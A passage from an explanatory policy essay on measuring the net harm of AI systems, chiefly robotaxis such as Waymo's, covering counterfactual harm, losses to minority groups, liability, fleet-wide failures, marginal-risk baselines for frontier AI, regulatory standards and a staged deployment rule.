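- Hospitals could ask patients who have harmed themselves about recent contact with chatbots, friends, doctors and helplines. They would need to ask the same questions of equally distressed people who had not harmed themselves, because distress makes people more likely to seek any kind of support.

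Some of the missing data may come out through investigations. ABC News reported in June 2026 that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its users (*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*).

Companies could also introduce new safeguards to randomly chosen users first and, with users' consent, compare the two groups' later hospital visits for self-harm. If 0.5% of users would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction would require about 70,000 people in each group. With participants whose risk was 10%, it would require about 3,200. Such a trial would measure only the safeguard's effect, because measuring the effect of the chatbot itself would require some participants to go without a chatbot.

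## Judging a lower total: who is harmed and who answers for it

Suppose an AI system prevents ten deaths but kills three people who would otherwise have lived. Its net harm is −7, the same as for a system that prevents seven deaths and causes none. Many people would consider the first system worse.

The public-health argument is that a net saving of seven lives matters more than how that total is reached. A neurosurgeon quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares driverless cars to a treatment so effective that researchers end the trial early, because continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. But doctors also care whether the treatment itself causes deaths.

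### New victims

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm to an individual. An action harms a person if they would have been better off under a default action, such as no treatment. With *U* as a number for how well off the person is:

harm = average of max(0, *U* under the default − *U* under the action)

benefit = average of max(0, *U* under the action − *U* under the default)

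Comparing totals shows only the average change in how well off people are, which is benefit minus harm. Large benefits combined with large harms can therefore look the same as small benefits with no harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have lived without it.

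| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 20 |
| Saved by the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by the treatment, would have lived without it | 0 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 30 | 30 |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never harms anyone.

That conclusion depends on the default. Suppose treatment 2 is already standard, and each patient's outcome under one treatment is independent of their outcome under the other. If everyone switches to treatment 1, 16 of every 100 patients will die who would have lived under treatment 2, so the treatment judged harmless harms 16% of patients relative to that default. Another 16 of every 100 will live who would have died under treatment 2.

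It is also impossible to count new victims from totals. Waymo's figures imply 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. The robotaxis could have prevented 841 crashes and caused none, prevented 1,023 and caused 182, or anything in between, depending on how many of the 182 human drivers would also have had. Incident reports can narrow this range by separating crashes that a human-driven car would also have had, such as being hit at a red light, from new kinds of harm, such as the dragging in the Cruise crash.

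One response is to accept a smaller total gain in return for fewer new victims. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) describes four hypothetical patients who each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30 points, but in four of the eight cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 points and only two such cases. The second plan is better if avoiding each such case is worth more than half a point. Similarly, a system that prevents ten deaths and causes three is worth using unless a death it causes counts more than 3.3 times as much as a death it prevents.

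The best argument against any extra weight is that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. If the ten deaths and the three would fall at random among a million people, the system lowers everyone's risk of dying by 7 in a million. All of them, including the three who will die, could reasonably agree to it in advance. This argument fails if people can predict which group the three will come from.

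### Comparisons that run in a circle

A regulator might try to limit new victims by choosing whichever option leaves fewer people worse off. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that this rule can fail when there are more than two options. They rank six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cured without side effects), and compare three hypothetical treatments.

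| Treatment | Results, with rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Half of the patients on strong antibiotics develop extensively resistant tuberculosis. This is worse for those who would otherwise have had only latent tuberculosis, but better for those who would have died. If that half includes everyone who would have died, a third of all patients do worse than without treatment. If it includes none of them, half do worse. A trial can't show which is true, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. In either case, at least as many patients gain as lose, so strong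 antibiotics pass the test.

The same reasoning gives the same range for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones, so weak antibiotics pass too. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off. A clinic that followed the rule would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

The circle appears because the rule depends only on how many people do worse, not on how much worse they do. A patient who dies instead of surviving counts the same as one who recovers with nausea instead of without it. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a value and compare the averages. Each treatment then has a single number, so the ranking can't run in a circle.

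But someone has to choose the values. If we use the ranks as values, all three treatments tie at 3.5. The table shows two other scales that keep the six outcomes in the same order.

| Values for outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics rank best on the first scale and worst on the second. Averages make the ranking consistent, but people can still disagree about which consistent ranking is right.

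Sawant and Stensrud built their example to produce a circular ranking, and the problem doesn't arise when the only outcomes are life and death. It is also less of a problem for Richens and colleagues' definition, which measures the size of each loss. But giving losses extra weight can favour whichever treatment patients already have. If the ranks in the example are used as values, the average gain from any switch between its treatments equals the average loss, so any extra weight on losses rules out every switch. A regulator choosing between human drivers, driver assistance and robotaxis should therefore estimate the expected harm of all three on one scale and disclose how much extra weight it gives to new victims.

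### Gains for most people and losses for some

A lower total can also hide greater harm to one group, such as pedestrians, older patients or speakers of a particular language. For example, a medical program might work well in a country's main language but badly in another.

| Patients | Number | Serious errors without AI | Serious errors with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the main language | 90,000 | 450 | 270 | −180 |
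| Speakers of the other language | 10,000 | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| All | 100,000 | 500 | 360 | −140 |

Errors fall by 28% overall but rise by 80% among patients who speak the other language. Everyone might accept the three deaths in the earlier example in advance, because anyone could be a victim. These patients don't have that reason to agree, since they can see that their own risk is rising.

A defender of totals can reply that analysts should publish a separate one for each group. Here, that would also reveal a better option. If the clinics used the program only for speakers of the main language, errors would fall by 180 instead of 140, and no group would be worse off. But separate totals help only if the analyst thinks to look at the right group and has enough data. In a language group of 1,000 patients, the same change in error rates would take errors from 5 to 9, an increase that could easily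 be due to chance.

Sometimes there is no way to separate the groups. A city that lets robotaxis carry passengers also exposes pedestrians to them. If passengers gained and pedestrians lost, the city would have to weigh one against the other. In the language example, harm to the smaller group would have to count 4.5 times as much as harm to the larger one (180 ÷ 40) to cancel the gain. Some people would reject any such trade-off and require that no group be worse off. That rule protects minorities, but it also protects groups that were unusually safe to begin with, and it could block a system that saves many lives because of a small loss to a few people. A reasonable compromise is to require a fix or a restricted rollout when a group clearly loses, and to demand much larger gains for other groups if neither is possible.

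The same choice arises in content moderation, where wrongful removals may mainly affect one community while another receives most of the abuse. Publishing wrongful removals and missed abuse separately for each community doesn't settle how to weigh them, but it prevents a platform from hiding one community's loss in an average.

### Responsibility

A company that causes a preventable death can't excuse it by pointing to deaths it prevented elsewhere. Drivers owe care to each person on the road, so someone who drives carefully for 30 years and then carelessly hits a pedestrian is still liable to that pedestrian.

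Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, follows this view. To win a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused them harm. The court doesn't offset that harm by counting other people the defendant saved. For medical negligence, Richens and colleagues suggest that the natural default for comparison is the care the patient would have received under standard clinical practice. This comparison is still counterfactual, but it concerns one person rather than a population.

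Total harm has some relevance in court. In many US states, courts judge a product's design partly by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A manufacturer can use overall safety figures to defend a risk that it couldn't have avoided without creating a larger one, but those figures are a poor defence for a fault it could have fixed.

Holding a company liable for the deaths its system causes is a separate decision from banning the system. If a company's cars cause three deaths and prevent ten, it can compensate the three families while the cars stay on the road, and having to pay gives it a reason to prevent further deaths. Liability could lead companies to hold back useful systems, because they pay for the harm they cause and get nothing for the harm they prevent. But if careless human drivers would have caused the ten deaths, they would have owed compensation too,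 so the total owed should fall as the safer system replaces them. Many drivers carry too little insurance to pay for a death, though, so a company that can pay in full could still end up paying more than they would have.

Repeated failures can matter to both decisions. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but similar incidents had occurred in May, and Waymo had recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo still provided more than half a million trips a week on surface streets across its markets.

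Waymo's low crash rate was a weak argument against the ban because the company's published comparison leaves out freeways. Also, the people most at risk were road workers, who don't benefit from the passengers' rides. The ban could still increase harm if Waymo's passengers switch to more dangerous drivers. But the regulator didn't have to prove that robotaxis were worse on average before acting on a specific fault that had returned after an attempted repair.

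### How much safer the public wants automated cars to be

Surveys suggest that lower total harm wouldn't be enough to persuade many people to use an automated car. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey that compared such a car with a "competent and careful" human driver.

| Safety of the automated car | Share willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe than a careful driver | 3.7% |
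| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

A self-driving car slightly less safe than a careful driver could still prevent many crashes, because the average driver is less safe than a careful one. But hardly anyone would use such a car.

People may apply a lower standard to allowing automated cars than to riding in one. In a second British survey, from February 2025, the share who supported the widespread introduction of automated cars almost doubled if the cars would cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 10% rather than leave it unchanged. But in older research, the public accepted self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75–80% less risk. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet this standard, but the company hasn't driven enough miles to show whether its cars meet it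 for deaths.

Researchers and commentators explain the higher standard in several ways. Most people think they drive better than average, so a self-driving car that only matches the average seems less safe than driving themselves. Passengers also can't control the risk, and a mistake by software can look more avoidable than one by a tired person. Overconfidence is a bad reason for a regulator to demand more safety, but lack of control is a better one, particularly for pedestrians, who never chose to share the road with the cars.

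Some opposition to driverless cars is about jobs and inequality, which a better crash rate wouldn't address. In a national survey by UC San Diego, over 60% of Americans expected to avoid riding in them. About 85% thought the cars would eliminate jobs in ride-hailing and delivery if they became common, and over 46% thought they would widen the income gap.

### When every copy fails together

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but robotaxis running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, as the three cars near Burlingame did on a small scale. A good record in ordinary conditions may therefore be poor evidence about rare events that affect the whole fleet.

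A mild example occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

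A small increase in demand can cause this kind of failure. Suppose 70 remote workers, the number Waymo says it employs, can each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 100 the queue grows by 30 every minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are stopped in the road.

SFCTA counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This is probably the number of stoppages rather than separate cars, since ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city. At least three stalled robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on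 hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

A 40-minute delay could kill a patient, but it wouldn't appear in Waymo's crash rate because no car hit anything. At a city hearing about the outage, Waymo said its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure is relevant to whether the cars should be in the city, but it doesn't show how they would perform in the next emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

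The power cut would have jammed the streets anyway, and human drivers block ambulances too, so some of the delay may not have been net harm. A similar failure happened in Wuhan, China, where at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road on March 31, 2026. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic and that China suspended new robotaxi licences.

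A clean record can be misleading. Suppose human drivers cause 2 deaths a year in a town, and 1,000 robotaxis take over their driving. The robotaxis never crash in normal conditions, but each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that a shared fault makes every car kill one person. The expected number of deaths is 5 a year, two and a half times the human figure, yet there is a 95% chance of no deaths in the first ten years.

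To be 95% confident that the robotaxis kill fewer than 2 people a year on average, the town would need about 1,500 years without such a failure. A larger fleet wouldn't shorten that time, because every car has the same fault. Waymo's 271 million miles are therefore strong evidence about ordinary crashes but much weaker evidence about shared failures. Exposure to shared failures is better measured by the number of power cuts, earthquakes or software updates the fleet has been through.

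Identical software has an advantage too, since a company can correct a fault in every car at once. After the power cut, Waymo gave its whole fleet more information about outages. Its staff can also rehearse for emergencies before they happen. At the hearing, however, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster, so outsiders can't judge how well prepared it is.

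### Marginal risk

The argument over totals is harder to settle for frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, because the harms they worry about most may never have happened. These companies increasingly assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline, instead of *absolute risk*, the total. This means subtracting the baseline from the total, as with net harm. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this approach sensible in general. If criminals can already find the instructions they want in a library, a model that refuses to provide them prevents little harm.

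The dispute is about the baseline, which could be human performance, the technology available in 2023, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to conclude that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

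The reasoning is that one company's strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model elsewhere. Williams and colleagues object that a company can't easily tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harm also grows with the number of users. If two chatbots give dangerous advice to people thinking about suicide, more people are at risk than if one does.

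Small increases can also add up. If every new model adds 5% to the risk from the models before it, each developer can call its own contribution small, but total risk more than doubles after 15 models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) warns that this can happen when the baseline includes AI models already on the market. A fixed baseline from before modern AI would reveal the increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the practice of measuring risk against existing models with US aviation, where the limit on the most dangerous failures is one in a billion per flight-hour, whatever other aircraft do.

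The essay *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't entitled to continue just because another is equally careless. A reader replied with an example in which several developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first such AI determines what happens, and there is a 90% chance that its developer has failed to make it safe.

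| Number of developers | Chance that everyone dies | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, the total risk is 89%, but each can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Together these contributions add up to less than 9 points, so about 80 points of the risk don't appear in anyone's marginal assessment, even though all of it would disappear if the three stopped. A competitor baseline can therefore help one company predict the effect of acting alone, but it is a bad way for a government to decide how much risk the whole industry may create.

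### A baseline for something that has never happened

Analysts can measure how often human drivers crash, but for a catastrophe with no precedent they have only a count of zero, which is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a type of disaster hasn't happened in 80 years, its yearly probability could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

Researchers can build a baseline by estimating risk factors separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers first estimate each factor assuming attackers get no significant benefit from AI. They then estimate the risk again assuming every attacker makes full use of AI, and treat the difference as marginal risk.

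Researchers can check some of these models against later events. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage but yearly losses hardly change, they should review it, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests. This check works for frequent crimes such as ransomware, but it can't confirm a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of human extinction, because we would expect almost every year to pass without extinction whether the estimate is right or a hundred times too high.

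For some catastrophes, the baseline risk without AI is zero. An AI system can't escape human control in a world that has no such systems, so compared with that world, AI adds all of the risk. If competitors are building similar systems anyway, the risk added by one company can look close to zero. Better data wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because one side is asking whether all companies should stop and the other is asking whether one company should.

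## Setting a rule for deployment

To decide whether to allow an AI system, a regulator needs a standard as well as measurements. Each of the four main candidate standards requires different evidence.

| Standard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No unreasonable defect | Incident reports, system logs, tests and a documented safety argument |
| As safe as the average human | Harm and exposure for the system, and a matched human benchmark |
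| As safe as a careful and competent human | Tests of the system's behaviour, or an estimate of how often careful people cause harm |
| Lower total harm | All four parts of net harm, including what the system replaces |

A regulator can look for defects without exposure data, such as miles driven. Comparing a system with careful drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully.

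A system can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose average drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers have 2. The table compares four hypothetical robotaxi services.

| Service | Injury crashes per million miles | What its miles replace | No unreasonable defect | Average human | Careful human | Lower total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Average driving | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
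| B | 1.5 | Average driving for a quarter of its miles, otherwise nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C, which has a known fault that its company could fix | 0.5 | Average driving | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D | 5 | Drunk driving, with 20 crashes per million miles | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Service B drives better than a careful person, but every million miles it causes 1.5 crashes and prevents only 1. Requiring every service to match a careful driver would keep out A and D, both of which prevent injuries. A regulator needs at least the total-harm standard, which is the only one that stops B, and the defect standard, which is the only one that makes C's company fix its fault.

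### Rules for automated driving

*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by Germany's Ethics Commission for the transport minister, is close to the total-harm standard. The commission considers licensing justifiable only if automated driving promises less harm than human driving, which it calls "a positive balance of risks". If that condition is met, it accepts the unavoidable risks that remain. But it also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and it accepts programming cars to minimise the number of casualties only if this lowers the risk equally for every road user. The German federal government welcomed the report and adopted an action plan based on it (Bundesregierung, 2017). The commission's 20 rules don't specify a benchmark, an outcome or a level of confidence, so two regulators could calculate the balance differently.

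Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim sets a counterfactual baseline in law. The government can't authorise vehicles under the Act until Parliament approves the principles. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects them to reach Parliament in 2027.

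The government's draft principles, published in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), are based on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The British government decided against a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, crash rates vary between roads, and local police data are sometimes unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

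These are good reasons to test behaviour first, but the draft assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will improve road safety overall. Service B shows how that assumption can fail. The government must report every year on whether the vehicles are meeting both aims, and for this it will need data on the trips they replace.

The rule will also need two human benchmarks. The draft says comparisons should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in comparable places. That is right for the careful-driver standard, but an estimate of how safe the roads would otherwise be must also include drunk and distracted drivers.

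International rules use the careful-driver standard too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation requiring automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the draft's other main requirement, that the system be free from unreasonable safety risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their vehicles, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The competent-driver and unreasonable-risk requirements both concern how the vehicle performs, so a car could meet them even if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

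The EU has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, but only in small series with a cap on registrations, as Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* explains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules and removed the cap for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

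The 2022 version of the EU rules suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet that standard, a manufacturer would need about 900 million miles without a death, and a small series of vehicles could hardly drive that far. Approval therefore has to depend mostly on tests and safety arguments.

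### Incident duties in AI laws

Laws that cover AI in general focus on incident reporting. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2027 for most systems | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
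| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incidents, including deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model | Critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
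| Exposure data required | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual baseline required | No | No | No |

The EU's duty for high-risk systems was due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

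SB 53 contains a crude counterfactual test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model outputs if people could already find that information in a similar form elsewhere. This narrows the risks the law covers, but the law doesn't require developers to estimate how much harm would have happened without the model.

These laws can give early warning of a new danger, as NHTSA's crash-reporting order does for cars. But without data on how much the models are used, they can't show which developer's models are safer. Adding the number of users or hours of use to each developer's reports would be an easy improvement.

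### Deploying early or waiting

A strict standard can also cause harm by delaying a useful system. Kalra and Groves's 2017 study for RAND used 500 scenarios to compare allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
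| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Automated cars reach 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first few years contribute little to the difference of 520,000 lives. In any year:

lives saved = deaths without the cars × share of miles × reduction in the death rate

With 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 200 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800. An early launch saves many more lives mainly because it brings forward the years when the cars are both common and very safe.

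That depends on the model's assumptions. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs that users choose, including how fast people adopt automated vehicles, how fast the vehicles improve, whether older ones can be upgraded, and how much extra driving they cause. The model calculates the consequences of these inputs but does not predict the inputs themselves.

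An early launch saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions they explored, and in the short term under nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. But that is only as convincing as the range of conditions. The most important assumption is that cars learn by driving, so that widespread use makes them safer sooner. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, which RAND disclosed, saying that he had no influence on the work.)

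Waymo's record since then weakens Kalra and Groves's assumption that self-driving cars were unlikely to improve rapidly without widespread use. After 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80–85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles each year, so this was a tiny amount of driving. If a small fleet can become that safe, requiring a large safety advantage before mass deployment would cause fewer deaths than Kalra and Groves estimated. The comparison is imperfect because they modelled deaths, and Waymo's data on deaths are still limited.

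The same record is also an argument against making Waymo wait much longer where its cars replace human driving. Once a system is far safer than the people it replaces, further delay allows harm that the system would have prevented, and there is little left to gain from waiting. Waymo has also continued to find faults through public driving, such as its cars' response to a citywide power cut, so wider use still helps it improve the cars.

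### The case for waiting

Early failures could turn the public against the technology. Kalra herself said that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry, and that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

The RAND scenarios give a rough idea of how likely a backlash must be to justify waiting. Suppose an early launch would save 1.1 million lives, or none if there were a backlash, while a late launch would save about 580,000 with no risk of one. Waiting would then save more lives on average only if the chance of a backlash were above 47%, since 53% of 1.1 million is about 580,000. A backlash that only delayed the cars by a few years would have to be even more likely to justify waiting.

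So far, backlashes have been limited. California withdrew Cruise's licence after the 2023 dragging crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, but Waymo kept growing. China suspended new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan failure, which affected more companies.

Deployment can also be hard to reverse. Smith and Wansley argue in *Regulating Robotaxis* that governments have only a short time to set conditions before robotaxis become popular and politically entrenched. They point to Uber, which established itself in many cities before governments could enforce existing rules or write new ones. If robotaxis drive other transport out of business, people will also depend on a few companies that could raise fares.

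Smith and Wansley nevertheless welcome robotaxis with conditions, partly because a few fleet owners are easier to regulate than millions of drivers. A regulator can stop a fleet quickly, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways, but it can't quickly restore bus routes that have closed or cars that people have sold. A good compromise is to deploy early in small numbers, with licences that expire, and to keep the alternatives running until the evidence is strong.

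### A staged rule

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, recommend regulations that adapt as the technology develops. A staged rule does this by allowing a service to expand only if it meets three conditions:

- The upper 95% limit on net harm is below zero.
- No listed group, such as pedestrians, is worse off.
- No incident has revealed a defect that the company hasn't fixed.

Suppose a new service in the invented city has 1 injury crash per million miles. Half of its miles replace average driving, so every million miles also prevents 2 such crashes. Nobody else's behaviour changes and no harm moves elsewhere. The table shows typical results as the miles accumulate.

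| Miles so far | Crashes caused | Crashes removed | Best estimate of net harm | Upper 95% limit | Expand? | Chance that this service passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | 4 | −2 | +2.3 | No | 14% |
| 5 million | 5 | 10 | −5 | +0.5 | No | 44% |
| 10 million | 10 | 20 | −10 | −3.0 | Yes | 79% |
| 20 million | 20 | 40 | −20 | −10.9 | Yes | 98% |

The last column allows for luck in the number of crashes. For example, with 10 crashes observed, the highest plausible average is 17.0, and subtracting the 20 crashes removed gives −3.0. At 2 million miles, this service passes only if it has no crashes, even though it halves the harm from the driving it affects.

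Failing a good service causes harm, because every 10 million miles of delayed expansion means 10 more injury crashes. A regulator could therefore accept less certainty for small expansions, where a mistake would do less harm. At 75% confidence, the upper limit on net harm after 2 million miles is just below zero, so the service could grow a little. Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. If the results show with similar confidence that net harm is above zero, the regulator should shrink or stop the service.

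The table also treats the number of crashes removed as known. If only 30% of the miles replaced average driving, a typical result would pass after about 85 million miles instead of 6 million. The regulator should use the lowest credible estimate of that percentage, which would give the operator a reason to pay for good passenger surveys.

Checking that a small group is no worse off takes much more data. Suppose a tenth of the crashes injure pedestrians, so that after 10 million miles the service has caused 1 such crash and prevented 2. The upper limit on the number caused is 4.7, so pedestrians could still be worse off. Ruling that out would take about ten times as many miles as it does for all crashes together.

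The regulator could instead stop the service only when the data show that pedestrians are worse off. That would require at least 6 pedestrian crashes, three times the number removed. If the service doubled the harm to pedestrians, the regulator would have a 79% chance of missing it. A better approach is to set each group a tolerance that shrinks as the fleet grows, and to investigate every pedestrian crash in the meantime.

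The defect condition also needs a definition of "fixed". A few million miles without a recurrence after a software update are weak evidence that a fault as rare as Cruise's is gone. The operator should recreate the failure in tests and show that the new software handles it. If the failure happens again, as it did when Waymo's cars entered another freeway construction zone, approval to drive in those conditions should be suspended until the operator finds a better fix.

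Waymo's own figures show why the rule should apply to each city separately. Suppose that half of its passenger-carrying miles replace average driving, and that the share of miles it drives empty is the same everywhere as in California. Across its five cities, Waymo has 182 injury crashes, with an upper limit of 206, and removes about 274, so it passes the first condition. In Los Angeles, it has about 58 and removes 45, so it fails that condition. Better data on what passengers would otherwise have done could change either result.

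### Gaming the measure

Once expansion depends on a number, an operator has a reason to improve the number without reducing harm.

| Method | How it works | Disclosure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy roads | If a car has 1 crash per million miles on easy roads and 5 on hard ones, moving from 50% to 80% easy roads cuts its average from 3 to 1.8 | Miles and crashes by road type, area and time of day |
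| Choosing a weak benchmark | Comparing new robotaxis with all cars gives the AI credit for newer brakes | Results against several benchmarks, including newer cars on the same roads |
| Choosing a convenient outcome | With ten independent outcomes and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one looks significantly better | A main outcome chosen in advance, and results for all the others |
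| Choosing when to apply | A service with zero net harm has up to a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate checks | Dates or mileages for checks set in advance, and every failed check |
| Giving control back before a crash | The operator counts the crash as human driving | All crashes within 30 seconds of the system being on |

Operators have good reasons for some of these choices. An operator that starts on easy roads is being careful, and the regulator should let it expand on similar roads. But the operator should not use that record to argue for access to harder ones. Publishing the raw counts would also let outsiders check the operator's choices, as researchers did with Waymo's reports.

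American regulators couldn't apply this rule nationally to most robotaxi companies today, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The president of IIHS said the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Companies already record where their cars drive, so a regulator could require them to publish their mileage as a condition of the first licence.
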